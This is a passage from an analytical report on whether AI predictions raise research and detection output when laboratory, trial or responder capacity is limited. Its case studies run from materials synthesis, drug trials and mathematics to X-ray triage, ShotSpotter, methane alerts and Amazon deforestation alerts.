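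A laboratory that tests 100 candidates a year at a 1% success rate makes one discovery a year. If AI proposes ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the laboratory still tests 100 and makes one discovery. If AI ranks the candidates well enough to lift the success rate to 5%, the laboratory makes five discoveries with the same staff and equipment.

Ranking candidates helps only if there are more of them than the laboratory can test. The table assumes that 1% of all candidates would succeed and that the laboratory runs 100 tests a year.

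| Candidates available | Discoveries with no ranking | With a ranking that raises the rate to 5% | With a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 100 |

With 100 candidates, the laboratory tests them all, so their order makes no difference. If there are 10,000 candidates and the ranking is perfect, every test succeeds, and the laboratory can make more discoveries only by running more experiments.

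Laboratories therefore have more to gain from better information than American forces had in Iran, where they already used only about one weapon per target. A laboratory that fails 99 times in 100 uses nearly all its capacity on failures, and better prediction can free some of that capacity without new equipment.

### Choosing what to test

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this search. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's theory or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success, q. The scientists test the most promising candidate first and work down the list. If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, they keep going as long as q is at least c, and they stop at the first success. If z candidates are worth testing, then

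chance of a discovery = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z)

The average number of tests is smaller than z, because a search that succeeds early ends early.

Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million and a test costs $2 million. A candidate is then worth testing if its chance of success is at least 2%. Better prediction could change the search in two ways.

| Predictions | Candidates worth testing | Chance for each | Chance of a discovery | Average tests | Average profit |
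|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 3% | 46% | 15.2 | $15m |
| AI rules out most candidates | 5 | 15% | 56% | 3.7 | $48m |
| AI finds more good candidates | 40 | 5% | 87% | 17.4 | $52m |

AI more than triples profit in two cases, but it cuts laboratory work by three quarters in one and increases it in the other. Agrawal and colleagues show that laboratory work can fall or rise, so better prediction does not necessarily lengthen the laboratory queue.

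They also compare testing candidates one after another with testing them all at once. In the last row, testing one at a time takes 17.4 tests on average. If each test took a year, the search would average more than 17 years, and few companies would wait that long. A company that tested in a single batch couldn't stop after a success, so the best it could do is an average profit of $24 million, with 18 tests. If each test took a week, testing one at a time would take about four months and keep the full $52 million. Faster testing is therefore worth most to laboratories that learn from each result before the next test. This is the argument for "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run the experiments and software picks the next ones.

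They argue that a research system can get stuck with slow tests in large batches because nobody wants to pay for faster testing until predictions are good. They warn that the gains from AI may not arrive "without significant investment in testing capacity". Data on failures would improve the predictions, but it often stays in laboratory notebooks.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from real laboratories. It assumes that a positive test is always right and that the predicted probabilities are accurate. In a later paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. In their model, scientific productivity is the productivity of the four stages multiplied together, so doubling any one doubles the total, but a stage close to zero keeps the total close to zero. They name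 experiments and clinical trials as stages that could hold back output for a long time.

Difficulty choosing the right question may also hold back AI-driven discovery. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes experiments on ranking hypotheses automatically. Scoring hypotheses by a model's confidence worked better than asking a language model to judge them, but it was still far from reliable, and the test used only hypotheses that scientists had already published. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) reports a simulation with three variables in which an AI system proposed simple theories and then chose experiments where the theories disagreed. This drew the experiments towards small differences between incomplete theories and away from the places where something unexpected was happening. More experiments of the same kind would have helped little.

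Real research may show a similar narrowing. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the threefold gap may overstate AI's effect.

### How much faster thinking can speed up research

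Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates the extent of these limits. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and applies the weak-link reasoning that Charles Jones applied to the whole economy. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the middle of his earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific fields. Those estimates came from variation in the people on research teams, so they are only a rough guide to tasks done by machines.

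About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of that became infinitely productive, and the laboratory moved the money it saved to its other tasks, research would speed up by a factor of

(1 − 1/3)^(−1/(1 − 0.5)) = (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

This overstates AI's potential effect, because much of the money buys microscopes, centrifuges, materials and buildings, which software can't replace. If AI does half of these tasks, the one third in the formula becomes one sixth and the limit falls to 1.44.

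AI can also take over work that people do now. The next table gives the highest possible speed-up if AI and all other research machines became infinitely productive.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Automating the last tasks in a research field brings far larger gains than automating the first. AI could eventually take over almost every task in a field like pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, people and ordinary equipment still do a large share of the work, and Benjamin Jones expects modest gains there even from superhuman AI.

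*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that without large investments in laboratories, automated idea generation will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". Materials science has had the longest time to see whether this happens.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Google DeepMind (2023) presented GNoME, an AI system that predicts new crystals. It had produced 2.2 million structures, according to Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory that helped supply its training data. The researchers predicted that 380,000 of them were stable and gave these to the Materials Project, a public database.

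The researchers call a crystal "stable" if they estimate, by calculation, that the same atoms could not reach a lower energy as another compound or mixture of compounds. The calculation usually assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

DeepMind said that outside laboratories had already independently made 736 of the 380,000 predicted structures, or about 0.2%. This shows that some of the predictions are right, but 0.2% isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

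The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates on the list were at once new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Even if a crystal forms as predicted, existing materials may be better for every use, and a laboratory can find that out only by measuring the crystal's properties.

### The A-Lab and its critics

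*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to close this gap between predicted and real materials. The A-Lab at Berkeley used computer calculations to choose target materials and used language models trained on published research to propose recipes. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The laboratory measured each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the angles of the scattered rays show how the atoms are arranged. Software interpreted the result and proposed a better recipe if the first one failed.

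A-Lab reportedly made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace, a single A-Lab would need about 310 years to try once to make each of the 380,000 stable materials GNoME predicted. Trying only the best 1% would still take three years.

Other chemists soon disputed the robots' results. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which two elements were mixed at random across the same positions, whereas the prediction gave each element its own positions. Most of the rest had appeared in earlier publications. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could analyse the samples better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

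In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction*. After reanalysing the data by hand, they confirmed 36 of the successes and called four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. That leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

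The A-Lab let a small team run more experiments, but interpreting the results well became harder. The formula for discoveries depends on the true success rate, which the robots' software overstated. When an automated laboratory misinterprets its results, it also passes the errors to the software that picks the next experiment.

### Thirty-four attempts in Florida

For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida picked 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They tested these predictions by hand, melting the elements together with an electric arc, which is cheap and quick, and examining the results with X-rays.

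| Result | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| An ordered compound with the intended composition | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted compound | 10 |
| Another disordered compound | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Unclear, but not the predicted compound | 4 |

Chemists had already reported three of the eight successes, though the databases had not marked them as known. By the team's strictest standard, only three of the 34 were new compounds in the predicted form. The team also couldn't tell from the data whether three of the apparently disordered compounds were ordered, so the count of eight may be slightly low.

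Disorder, meaning a random arrangement of atoms, was the most common identifiable problem. Heat favours disorder, but calculations at absolute zero leave out this effect. The databases also disagreed about whether 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one of them were stable.

The team then looked for a simple way to predict which compounds would form. Eleven of the compounds passed three filters: a low predicted risk of disorder, a position below the stability limit in one of the databases, and a structure that would remain stable as its atoms vibrate. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Using the filters from the start would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73% and saved two thirds of the furnace time, about the same improvement as better ranking gives in the opening example. However, the team devised the filters after seeing the results, so the filters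 will probably work less well on new compounds.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also summarise earlier attempts.

| Experiment | What the researchers tried to make | Attempted | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | One well-understood family of compounds | 16 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | Database predictions | 16 | 7, of which 6 already known |
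| A-Lab, as corrected | Database predictions | 57 | 36, including known and disordered compounds |
| Florida team | Database predictions | 34 | 8, of which 3 already known |

The counts follow different rules, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a range from none to nearly all suggests that the choice of targets matters more than how many there are. Gautier and colleagues worked only with a kind of compound that chemists understand well, and chose targets that their calculations placed far below the stability limit. A short list of candidates that each have a 90% chance of success helps a laboratory much more than a list of hundreds of thousands.

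Robots can't make up for poor predictions by testing every candidate. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), automated experiments on inorganic materials are hard to scale when they need high temperatures or many steps. More software also won't shorten the week that an arc-melted sample needs in a furnace if the chemist wants to see whether order appears slowly.

### GPT-5 and a robotic biology laboratory

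In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced an experiment in which GPT-5 chose the tests and robots ran them. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the machinery of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, and small changes can have effects that are hard to predict.

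GPT-5 designed recipes, software rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out, and the robots mixed and measured the rest. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies. The results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The robots tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates.

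| | Best earlier recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |

Not all of the 40% saving can be attributed to GPT-5. Between the second and third feedback rounds, the staff switched to a better DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best earlier recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The saving is also measured against a published recipe, so it doesn't show how well human scientists would have done with the same robots.

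The experiment does give an unusually detailed account of what slowed it down.

- Precision. At first, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%, because the robots dispensed some liquids unevenly. Staff changed the stock solutions, and the typical difference fell to 17%.
- Ingredients. GPT-5 suggested so many new ones that the researchers asked it to rank them. They couldn't buy most of the enzymes it proposed.
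- Oxygen. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, which staff tested by hand, but only 0.29 grams in the tiny wells that the robots used for screening.
- Materials. OpenAI notes that when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions, the cost of the ingredients becomes the limit.

A reaction took about 20 hours, but a round took about a month on average. Much of that time went to other steps, such as running plates in batches, buying ingredients and improving the procedure, and many of these could get faster. OpenAI says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". This experiment supports that claim, since GPT-5 had more ideas than the laboratory could buy ingredients for.

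OpenAI also acknowledges that the team tested only one protein in one system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocol. The task suited robots unusually well because the protein glows green, so a machine can measure it in thousands of tiny wells. No similar test can show whether a drug helps a patient.

### Drugs discovered with AI

A new drug usually has to pass three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

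The figures for all drugs below come from the American biotechnology trade association BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Those for AI-discovered drugs come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

| Stage | Average time | Success rate, all drugs | Success rate, AI-discovered drugs |
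|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 80–90% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | About 40% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | No estimate |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | No estimate |

Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter Phase 1, 52 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3 and about 8 are approved. If 85% of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 1, 40% of those pass Phase 2, and the remaining drugs then do as well as ordinary ones, 34 of every 100 would reach Phase 3 and about 18 would be approved.

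AI would then more than double the number of new drugs per 100 candidates. It would also raise the number of Phase 3 trials, the largest and most expensive kind, from 15 to 34, and hospitals would have to find patients for all of them. Better candidates would bring more approved drugs only if trial capacity also grew or companies started trials of fewer candidates.

The higher rates are uncertain. Jayatunga and colleagues had few completed trials to study, and they considered the Phase 2 success rate in line with the industry's past rate. If only the Phase 1 advantage is real, about 13 of the 100 drugs win approval. Phase 1 is also a weaker test of a discovery method than Phase 2, because it mainly tests safety, and a safe drug may not work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites research by Tranchero and others suggesting that AI helps most at companies with enough expertise to discard its false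 leads.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that this took about 18 months.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and the molecule | About 18 months |
| First dose in a person (November 2021) to first Phase 3 patient (September 2026) | Nearly 5 years |
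| First Phase 3 patient to approval, if all goes well | 3 to 4 years |

The last row is the lead investigator's estimate, from *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), which the company published after dosing that patient on 9 September. Insilico calls GENESIS-IPF-3 the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. On the estimated schedule, choosing the protein and the molecule will have taken about a seventh of the total time. Even if AI had made both choices in a day, approval would come only 18 months sooner.

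The evidence that rentosertib works is still limited. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

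Patients in that trial took the drug for 12 weeks, so dosing accounts for little of the nearly five years. Companies also have to enrol patients, analyse results, raise money and agree the next trial with regulators. AI may shorten some of this, but a Phase 3 trial for a lung disease that worsens over months or years has to last long enough to see whether the drug slows it.

Some AI leaders expect much more. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That could happen if AI improved success rates so much that most trials just confirmed what everyone expected, or if regulators accepted smaller and shorter trials. So far, rentosertib has gone through its trial phases in the usual order.

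### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematics is a useful comparison because an AI system can produce a finished result without any physical work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

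That is a success rate of about 9%, lower than the Florida team's 24%. The lower rate hardly matters, because a failed attempt at a proof uses only computing, while a failed attempt at a crystal uses elements, furnace time and hours of analysis.

Computers can also check every step of a proof if a mathematician or an AI system writes it as code in a language such as Lean. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with such code, according to the Xena Project (2026), a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned a proof of about 15,000 pages into a computer-checked one in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

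That leaves about 400 of OpenAI's papers for people to check. The company withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If checking one paper took a specialist 20 hours, the 400 would take 8,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for four to five people. That's a small number, but each paper may need a specialist in its particular area of mathematics, and there may be only a few of them.

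Lean can verify that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians meant and decide whether the result is new and worth knowing. This human judgement is the remaining limit, but it is easier to expand than a network of trial hospitals because better tools can speed it up and more computer-checked proofs reduce the need for it.

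The contrast supports the idea of a physical limit, but several other differences could produce it.

- Newer AI. The mathematics came from an unreleased model of late 2026, while the protein experiment used GPT-5, an older one.
- Better training. Because computers can check proofs, a developer can give a model huge numbers of problems and reward correct answers. Biology offers far fewer clear answers to learn from, so AI may simply be better at mathematics.
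- Clearer goals. A problem on OpenAI's list already had a precise statement. Choosing which protein to attack or which crystal is worth making is a less well-defined question.
- Rules. Trials protect patients and produce evidence that regulators trust. A mathematician needs nobody's permission to attempt a proof.

The second difference is the hardest to separate from a physical limit, because slow experiments are one reason biology has so little training data. Past shortages of laboratory capacity may be partly why predictions in biology are poor. If so, more laboratories would raise both terms of the formula, first the number of experiments and later the success rate, as the new data improve the models.

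A cleaner test would keep the model and the problem the same and change only laboratory capacity. The protein experiment happened to come close. Its last round used 128 plates, up from 62 in the round before, and the recipes produced more protein at a similar cost per litre. But the researchers also changed how they scored GPT-5's proposals before the last round, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra plates alone.

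## What happens when alerts increase but responders do not?

Civilian alert systems allow cleaner comparisons than wars or laboratories, because some cities and hospitals have used an alert in one place but not another, or on some days but not others. These comparisons show how throughput changes when detection improves and the number of responders stays about the same.

| System | How it detects | Who responds | Comparison |
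|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray prioritisation, England | AI reads the image | Radiologists, scanner staff and lung clinics | Randomly chosen days with and without it |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | Machine learning, then a human check | Police patrols | Districts with and without sensors, before and after |
| MARS methane alerts, worldwide | Satellites, AI and scientists | Governments and energy companies | None, only counts of responses |
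| DETER forest alerts, Brazil | Analysts interpret satellite images | Environmental inspectors | Areas under cloud and under clear sky |

### Chest X-rays at the front of the queue

In England, a family doctor who suspects a lung problem usually orders a chest X-ray. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer reports on it, often after the patient has gone home. A suspicious report should lead to a CT scan and then a specialist clinic. The LungIMPACT trial, described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could speed up this process by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue.

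The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five hospital groups between July 2023 and December 2024. Software from the Indian company Qure.ai read all of them, and the person writing each report could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged suspicious X-rays for immediate reporting. The trial therefore measured the effect of reordering the queue and did not test whether AI helps people read X-rays.

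| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Even if every later step had moved forward by the same 13 hours, the 46 days to diagnosis would have shortened by only about 1%. The trial was designed to detect a ten-day gain. With 558 cancers, the results are compatible with anything from a 17% shorter to a 16% longer time to diagnosis, so they don't rule out a modest benefit.

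Most of the delay came after the report. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 2,766 scans done within 14 days met that target. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests, but they didn't measure that capacity, and one of their earlier results complicates the explanation.

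That result comes from Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, a trial that used no AI. A radiographer reported on the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under the usual arrangement, so a shortage of scanners is very unlikely to have been the only cause of the wait.

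The radiographer's speed helped because patients could go straight to the scanner instead of waiting for another appointment. The benefit may shrink at larger scale. The earlier trial included only 49 cancers, and a hospital can fit in a few extra scans a week. English family doctors request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year. If every hospital adopted same-day scans without adding scanner time, some patients would probably be scanned sooner while others waited longer.

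AI might save more time by catching what people miss. For 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software marked something abnormal on an X-ray that the human report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both the software and the report found something abnormal. The software may have marked something other than the cancer, and tumours that are hard to see may take longer to diagnose anyway. Following up every such mark would also take a lot of work. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and 81% needed no action.

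### Gunshot alerts and emergency calls

ShotSpotter adds cases to a queue, whereas prioritisation rearranged existing ones. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up loud noises, and machine learning identifies those that sound like gunfire. After a human reviewer confirms an alert, the police send officers. By one estimate, people report only about 12% of gunfire, so the sensors can alert police to many shootings they would otherwise miss.

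Chicago installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, compared changes in emergency response times in those districts with changes elsewhere. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer after installation, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

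The delays add about a minute to a typical five-minute wait for dispatch and nearly two minutes to a 13-minute wait for an officer to arrive. Only about 3% of the most urgent calls led to an arrest, so the 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

A 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares attributes the delay to the time officers spent on ShotSpotter alerts. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, and an average of about three officers spent 20 minutes on each, which adds up to about 75 hours of work a day. Alerts had the same priority as life-threatening calls, and the same patrols answered both. ShotSpotter lengthened dispatch times by 14% on days when a district had plenty of officers and by 27% when it had fewer.

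Queueing theory explains why spare capacity matters so much. In the simplest standard model, one responder takes cases in order, cases arrive at random, and the time each takes also varies at random. Then

average wait = average time per case × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the responder is busy. Suppose each case takes 20 minutes on average and new alerts raise ρ by five percentage points.

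| Busy before the alerts | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 80 minutes | 113 minutes |
| 90% | 180 minutes | 380 minutes |

The same extra work adds four minutes to the wait for a half-idle responder and more than three hours to the wait for a very busy one. Waits are much shorter in police districts because many officers share the calls, but they still rise steeply as the officers' spare time runs out.

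The number of alerts may not explain the whole delay in Chicago. Each additional alert in a district was associated with police arriving about eight seconds later, so the district average of six alerts a day would account for about 50 seconds, roughly half the overall effect. Chicago was opening new police data centres at about the same time, which could have contributed to the delay, although the results held when Topper and Ferrazares allowed for them. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, but dispatch times were complete and also show a delay.

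The alerts had no obvious benefit to offset these delays. Earlier research had found that ShotSpotter helped police respond faster to gunfire, but Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of gun victims. The alerts could still have saved a small number of lives without a detectable change in citywide counts.

Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that responses to the most urgent calls then became 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Only the difference, about two minutes, can be credited to the shutdown, and it is close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares measured after installation.

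The shutdown analysis is weaker evidence than the installation study. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, argues in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis was not peer reviewed, ignored seasonal changes in crime and reported headline numbers that can't be reproduced from its own data. The company wants its contract back, but its point about seasons is reasonable because the sensors were in the most violent districts, where gun crime may fall more in winter than it does elsewhere. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes a political dispute as well, with the mayor defending the findings and the chair of the council's public safety committee planning to challenge the method.

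### Methane alerts that nobody answers

Chicago's officers had to respond to alerts, but governments can ignore the UN's alerts about leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. In 2023, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses satellite data, AI and scientists' judgement to find large leaks, then notifies governments and companies for free.

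| | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3,500 | Over 5,000 |
| Share answered | 12% | 13% |
| Answered (calculated) | About 420 | About 650 |
| Unanswered (calculated) | About 3,080 | About 4,350 |

Responses seem to have roughly kept pace with alerts between October and June, but the comparison is rough because the October count covered only oil and gas, and UNEP has since extended the alerts to coal and waste. The response rate had improved much more in the previous year, from 1%. The October figures come from Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly* (2025) and the June figures from UNEP (2026).

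An answer to an alert means only that someone investigated and reported back. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Dividing 46 by 5,000 alerts would understate the success rate, because one leak can trigger many alerts. UNEP compares the total climate benefit to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. A single repair in Algeria stopped a leak that had lasted for decades. Without a comparison group, however, nobody knows how many of the leaks companies would have fixed anyway.

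Equipment shortages seem unlikely to explain most of the unanswered alerts, since UNEP says large leaks often need only simple repairs at little or no cost. Ten countries already answer at least 80% of their alerts. UNEP, quoted in New Energy World, blames technical barriers in some countries and a lack of priority in others.

*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency's advice to governments, proposes a 30-day timetable for the most urgent leaks, with most of that time set aside for administration. The operator has ten days to find the source and then fix it or plan a repair. Officials use the other twenty to assign the case, notify the company, check its answer and record the result. The agency also recommends giving officials the legal power to make companies respond and enough resources to follow up. More satellites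 would help little in a country where officials lack that power.

AI has helped MARS find leaks, and UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) credits AI with helping turn satellite observations into action. The low response rate suggests that further gains will come mainly from recipients acting on more of the alerts.

### Forest alerts that worked

Brazil's DETER system improved the outcome with less advanced technology. It uses satellite images to produce near-real-time alerts of forest clearing in the Amazon. Analysts interpreted the images in the years researchers studied. Environmental inspectors use the alerts to decide where to go and whom to fine.

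Inspectors go where clearing is worst, so simply comparing places with more and fewer fines could make fines appear to increase clearing. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to avoid this bias.

1. The satellite can't see through clouds, so it detects less clearing in cloudy areas.
2. With fewer alerts, inspectors issue fewer fines there.
3. If more forest then disappears in those areas than in similar ones under clear skies, the missing fines are the likely reason.

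The method works only if clouds don't affect clearing in some other way. The obvious problem is rain, which comes with clouds and makes forest harder to burn, so researchers have to account for the weather separately.

An early version of *Command and Control*, by Assunção and colleagues, estimated that deforestation from 2007 to 2011 was 75% lower than it would have been without fines, and found that the fines had no measurable effect on farm output. The Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* gave a related early estimate that the policy prevented the clearing of more than 59,500 square kilometres. The published version of *Command and Control* also concludes that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation, so the direction of the effect is better established than its exact size.

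DETER probably succeeded because finding the clearings had been the bottleneck. Before it began, inspectors relied on voluntary reports and struggled to reach sites in time. DETER's alerts gave them better information for work they were already doing, whereas Chicago's alerts added to patrols' workload. Fines can also deter people whom no inspector visits, so one response can have effects well beyond a single case.

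The 75% is an estimate of the effect of fines, and alerts alone would not have had that effect. Clearing rose after Jair Bolsonaro's government weakened enforcement in 2019, even though DETER kept running. It fell again after a new government strengthened enforcement in 2023. This is weaker evidence than the cloud comparison, because the change of government may also have affected what landowners thought they could get away with. *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (Leal Filho, Alves and colleagues, 2026) still describes monitoring systems such as DETER as essential to enforcement.

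### From patrols to missiles and factories

Chicago's patrols are most like the aircraft, tankers and crews of an air campaign. An officer is available again after 20 minutes, but unused officer time can't be saved for the next day, so too many alerts cause delays almost at once. A large missile stockpile can hide the same problem for weeks.

Commanders also have more choice than Chicago's dispatchers did, because they can leave a low-value target alone, as governments do with most methane alerts. Interceptor crews have less choice, and a false alarm could hurt them as much as it did Chicago's patrols, since an interceptor fired at nothing is not available for the next real missile.

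None of these studies involves a factory, or follows an organisation that hired staff or bought equipment because of its alerts. The X-ray trial is still a useful comparison because a missile order also goes through a series of steps. Negotiating the contract takes six of the 53 months in Park's JASSM schedule, so software that made the negotiation instant would save about 11% of the time and leave the other 47 months unchanged. X-ray prioritisation saved 1%.

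## Can AI expand physical capacity itself?

AI could raise a physical limit in three ways. It could help people get more out of existing weapons and machines, help engineers design weapons that are easier to make, or run the factories. So far the clearest gains come from simpler designs, and AI seems to have contributed little to most of those.

### Getting more from the same stock

Defenders can save interceptors by ignoring missiles that will land harmlessly. Suppose 100 missiles arrive, 30 of them heading for empty ground, and crews fire two interceptors at each. Software that identifies those 30 would cut use from 200 interceptors to 140. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, about three of the 70 dangerous missiles still get through. If one in 20 of the ignored missiles is actually heading for a target, one or two more get through. The defenders would save 30%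 of their interceptors but take about 50% more hits.

When Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israeli crews deliberately let some of the less destructive ones through to save interceptors, according to Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. The article, by a US Army air defence officer, doesn't mention AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies are developing AI that chooses between a laser and a missile for each drone, but gives no figure for missiles saved. Testing crews and software on the same recorded attacks would show whether the software chooses better.

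Scheduling software can recover machine time only where machines sit idle, and the THAAD line already runs at full capacity. Too few orders, rather than poor scheduling, held back the Tomahawk line. Software that predicts breakdowns could matter more at a plant with no substitute, but like the military's maintenance software, it lacks outcome figures. The best-measured case of AI tuning a physical process is still OpenAI's protein experiment, which cut costs by 40%, partly because of changes the staff made.

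In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect far larger gains from AI that directs people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories around the data. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains together.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
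| Average workers perform like the best ones | About 2 times |
| Average firms are run like the best ones | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

The figures for workers and firms come from studies of how much productivity varies today. Multiplying them may count some of the gain twice, since well-run firms probably have better workers too. Some firms also do better because they have better machines, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

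### Weapons designed for mass production

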